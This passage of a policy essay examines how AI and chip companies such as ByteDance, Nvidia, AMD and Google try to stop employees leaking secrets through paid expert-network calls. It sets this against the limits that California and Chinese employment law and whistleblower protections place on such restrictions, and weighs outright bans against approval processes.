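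In its bulletins, ByteDance also mixes leaks with remarks that merely embarrassed the company. In December 2025 it reported a former employee who had disclosed colleagues' job grades and work experience on Maimai and invented stories about staff changes, according to Dataconomy's *ByteDance fires 120 employees in major 2025 ethics crackdown* (2025). In the September 2026 bulletin, it complained of false posts about how hard people worked. ByteDance decides what counts as confidential or false, and the published accounts rarely include the employee's side.

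### Codes of conduct at American companies

American AI and chip companies often publish their rules for staff, but seldom publish how often staff break them. Nvidia's *Our Code* lists advisory roles and outside consulting among activities that may create a conflict of interest, and refers staff to an internal process for advance approval. The list doesn't mention expert networks, but a paid call is clearly a form of outside consulting, so the approval process applies. ByteDance instead tells its staff to refuse such calls.

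Nvidia's code separately forbids staff to discuss material non-public information about the company with anyone who has no valid need to know it, and a hedge fund's interest wouldn't count as a valid need. But many engineering details wouldn't affect the share price, so this rule doesn't cover them and Nvidia must rely on its other confidentiality rules to protect them.

The code also allows Nvidia's own staff to gather information about competitors only if it is publicly available or licensed to Nvidia. An unpublished method described by a rival's former engineer would normally be neither, because the engineer has no right to license a former employer's secret. If all AI companies adopted and enforced this rule, they would have less reason to use expert calls to learn one another's secrets, though investors and consultancies could still ask the same questions.

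Mark Longoria, an AMD employee, sold the company's sales figures through Primary Global Research. AMD's *Worldwide Standards of Business Conduct* (2021) tell staff to report concerns about any request or suggestion that they break company policy, as well as actual violations. An employee whom a caller pressed for confidential prices should therefore report the question even after refusing to answer. AMD also requires staff to protect information that customers and other companies entrust to it, which covers the kind of disclosure Walter Shimoon made about Apple while working for one of Apple's suppliers.

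AMD's 2021 standards treat outside employment as a conflict of interest and cover enquiries from analysts and investors under a separate heading. Both rules apply to a paid call with a hedge fund, so an employee might follow one and overlook the other. AMD's *Our Approach* page now refers to a "Global Code of Conduct", so the company may have replaced the 2021 wording.

Under Google's code of conduct as of 2024, staff should avoid advisory positions with competitors or business partners if the work could harm Google or appear to influence their judgement. This rule would cover a call with a rival developer. It applies less clearly to a call with an investment fund, which may be neither a competitor nor a partner. Google's confidentiality rules would still apply, but an employee who read only the rule on outside work might think the call was allowed.

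Each of these companies could remove the doubt with a sentence stating that outside consulting includes one-off paid calls, surveys and written screening questions, which make up most of what expert networks offer. The sentence should mention screening questions because an expert can start answering a client's questions before anyone has booked a call, as happened in the Lockheed Martin case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have made public

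The public debate about OpenAI's agreements with its staff has mostly been about whether they restrict criticism of the company, not paid consulting. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

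A non-disparagement promise restricts criticism of a company, while a confidentiality agreement restricts disclosure of its secrets. A former employee who tells an investor that the company's chatbot is worse than its rivals has disparaged the company but may not have revealed a secret. Neutrally explaining an unpublished training method reveals a secret without disparaging the company. OpenAI's decision to drop non-disparagement promises therefore didn't free former staff to discuss its methods.

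Because Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, it must have a public code of conduct covering all directors, officers and employees. Nasdaq doesn't require the code to address paid consulting specifically, so the code may cover it only through general rules on conflicts of interest.

### What expert networks can block

An employer can ask an expert network not to recruit its staff. The network records the request in its database, as GLG does, then leaves people who list that employer out of its recruiters' searches. A block can prevent even the first invitation, unlike a warning that an employee has to remember during a call.

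Block lists depend on accurate employer names. A ByteDance employee might list TikTok, Douyin or a local subsidiary, and the network has to recognise that each is part of ByteDance. A contractor who grades an AI company's model may work for a staffing platform, so a search for the AI company's employees wouldn't find that person. The employer also has to contact each network separately. Eleven requests could cover the largest networks, but more than a hundred smaller ones would remain, and an employee GLG had turned away could register with one of them.

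Networks also have to know where their experts currently work. AlphaSights' *Expert Code of Conduct* requires experts to provide accurate, verifiable information about their careers and affiliations, and to update it if it changes before a consultation. If an expert joined an AI company after signing up, AlphaSights would find out provided the expert reported it. The network could also check LinkedIn, but an expert who wanted to hide a new job could leave their profile unchanged.

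The AlphaSights code also forbids experts from presenting other people's work or ideas as their own. The rule is about plagiarism, but it could discourage an expert from collecting answers from colleagues before a call, as Longoria did with AMD's financial figures. The rule wouldn't stop an expert who credited the colleague.

A waiting period for former staff would make some of their knowledge less useful, especially to clients that are close behind. After a six-month wait, an open-weight developer with the average lag of four months would have passed the point its rival had reached when the expert left. A developer seven months behind, the upper estimate for cyber skills, would still be a month short of that point. These lags compare finished models, so they are a rough guide at best. A list of failed experiments could save a client money for years.

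The network could also tell the expert who the client is. A former researcher who knew that the caller worked for a competing developer could decline the call, or at least be more careful about questions on training. Clients have legitimate reasons to object. An expert who learns which fund is considering an investment could tell the company or sell the information to another investor.

A network could partly meet this objection by telling the expert only the client's type, its country, and whether it competes with any of the expert's recent employers. Third Bridge already collects similar information from consultancies for work on China, so the extra step would be to share some of it with the expert.

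### How far employers can restrict former staff

Many American AI companies are in California, where an employer can restrict current staff much more easily than former staff. State law voids almost any contract that prevents someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Since 2024 this has applied wherever and whenever the person signed the contract, and an employer breaks the law merely by including such a term. A clause barring researchers from all paid consulting for a year after they leave would probably be void.

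California's ban on noncompete agreements doesn't protect people who compete with an employer while still working for it. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a state appeals court upheld employees' promise not to do this. An AI company can therefore forbid its current researchers to advise a rival. A company can also usually justify restricting work that conflicts with its interests or uses its information, but a rule against all outside consulting goes further, because it also covers an engineer who advises a farm-equipment maker at the weekend.

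California law also allows the state's labour commissioner to pursue lost wages for employees punished for lawful conduct away from work. But in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), an appeals court held that the law only provides a way to enforce rights employees already have. An employee fired for taking an unauthorised expert call would therefore need some other right to rely on.

After employees leave, a company relies mainly on trade-secret law and their confidentiality agreements. These agreements can protect unpublished methods and supplier contracts long after employment ends, but they can't cover everything a former employee knows. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they would have kept a former employee out of his field indefinitely.

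An AI company that defined all knowledge of machine learning as confidential would risk the same result. A narrower agreement would also be more useful to employees. At an exit interview, the company could give examples of what the agreement covers, such as the results of failed training runs and the number of chips on order. Employees would then know what not to discuss and would find it harder to claim ignorance.

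Companies might try to get around the limits on contracts by asking networks to block former employees too. California's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge restrictions in contracts between businesses by their effect on competition, not void them automatically. A network's own six-month waiting period for all former staff would be fairly easy to defend. An agreement among the large AI companies and networks to block particular people from consulting would be much riskier.

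ByteDance has more options in China. Chinese law allows employers to impose non-compete agreements of up to two years on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with confidentiality duties, if the employer pays them during that time. But these agreements normally cover work for competitors, so a call with an investment fund might not break one. ByteDance also reports serious offenders to industry alliances. Dao Insights says companies share misconduct records through one of them, the Sunshine Integrity Alliance, which makes it harder for offenders to find work at other large platforms.

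An AI company has even less control over its suppliers' employees. Nvidia expects contractors and other service providers to act consistently with its code of conduct, but it can't dismiss a supplier's sales manager. Its contract with the supplier could require the supplier to forbid paid calls about Nvidia and report any approaches. The supplier would then have to tell its staff about the rule, including people who may never have seen the contract.

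### Conversations employers must allow

A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop people reporting suspected crimes. California bars employers from having rules that prevent staff from telling a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The SEC also prohibits anyone from obstructing reports to it about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over severance terms that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, so the rule can apply to private AI companies too.

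In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An approval process for outside consulting could create the same problem unless it clearly exempts reports to authorities.

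Employees in California may also disclose their working conditions, as long as they don't reveal trade secrets or other legally protected information. An engineer who told an investor that colleagues routinely worked 80-hour weeks might be protected. A policy that barred staff from saying anything about the company would therefore be too broad.

A company can restrict paid expert-network calls without stopping staff from reporting wrongdoing to a regulator.

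### A ban or an approval process

A ban is easy to understand. An employee who receives an invitation doesn't have to work out whether the topic is sensitive or who the client might be. A ban also makes the network's standard question about permission easier to answer truthfully. An employee would have to lie to claim permission, whereas under an approval rule they might persuade themselves that nobody would mind a single call.

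A ban could also deter people because an expert call pays little compared with a job at an AI company. For example, an employee might earn $400 from a call but lose $200,000 in stock options if the company found out. The expected loss would exceed the fee if the chance of detection were more than 0.2%. This threat is realistic, since ByteDance cancels the options of some serious offenders. But the calculation assumes that employees think about being caught, and those who see a call as harmless may not.

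One argument for requiring approval for calls, rather than banning them, is that the company would learn about the invitations its employees receive. If several employees reported invitations about the same data centre within a week, the company's security staff would know that somebody was interested in it and could warn the supplier. Under a ban, most employees would probably delete the invitation. Those who had already taken a call would have a reason not to report it, even if they now suspected that the client was a cover company.

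Approval also allows harmless work. An AI researcher may have useful knowledge of hospital software from an earlier job, and the network would normally keep them off projects about their current employer anyway. A total ban prevents those calls without protecting much. It could also push people towards clients willing to pay them under a false name, which Chinese state television alleged Capvision did.

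The weakness of an approval process is that the manager has to approve a conversation before it happens. The network may disclose the topic but not the client, and the caller can change the subject once the call starts. A busy manager may also approve a request because the topic sounds dull. The employee might then take the approval as permission to answer whatever the client asks, which could be worse than having no process.

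A company could combine the two approaches by banning paid calls about AI, its suppliers and its competitors, and requiring approval for other outside work. It could also ask staff to report every invitation, with a promise not to punish anyone for receiving one. This seems the best arrangement for a leading AI developer because it forbids the riskiest calls and still gives the company a record of who is approaching its staff.

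There is little evidence of how well these rules work. ByteDance told staff in September 2025 to refuse paid interviews and was still reporting violations in June 2026. Some of those interviews may have taken place before the warning, and the company gave no number to compare with the original ten. According to the official account, Han, the researcher in the Capvision case, also kept consulting despite his employer's ban. These cases show that a ban doesn't stop everyone, but not how many people it did stop.

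The evidence on what gets staff to report contacts is just as thin. The Lockheed Martin manager didn't report his first contact despite yearly training, but he reported the later ones after security staff spoke to him directly. He is only one person, and he knew the company was watching him, but his case suggests that a direct conversation may work better than an annual course.

AI companies could test whether a short briefing with examples makes staff less likely to accept paid calls. Many already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and they could send fake call invitations in the same way. One group of employees would get the briefing first, while another would get only the usual training. If the briefing cut the share who accepted from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical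 significance. The largest AI developers have enough staff for this, and the test would also show how many people reported the invitation.
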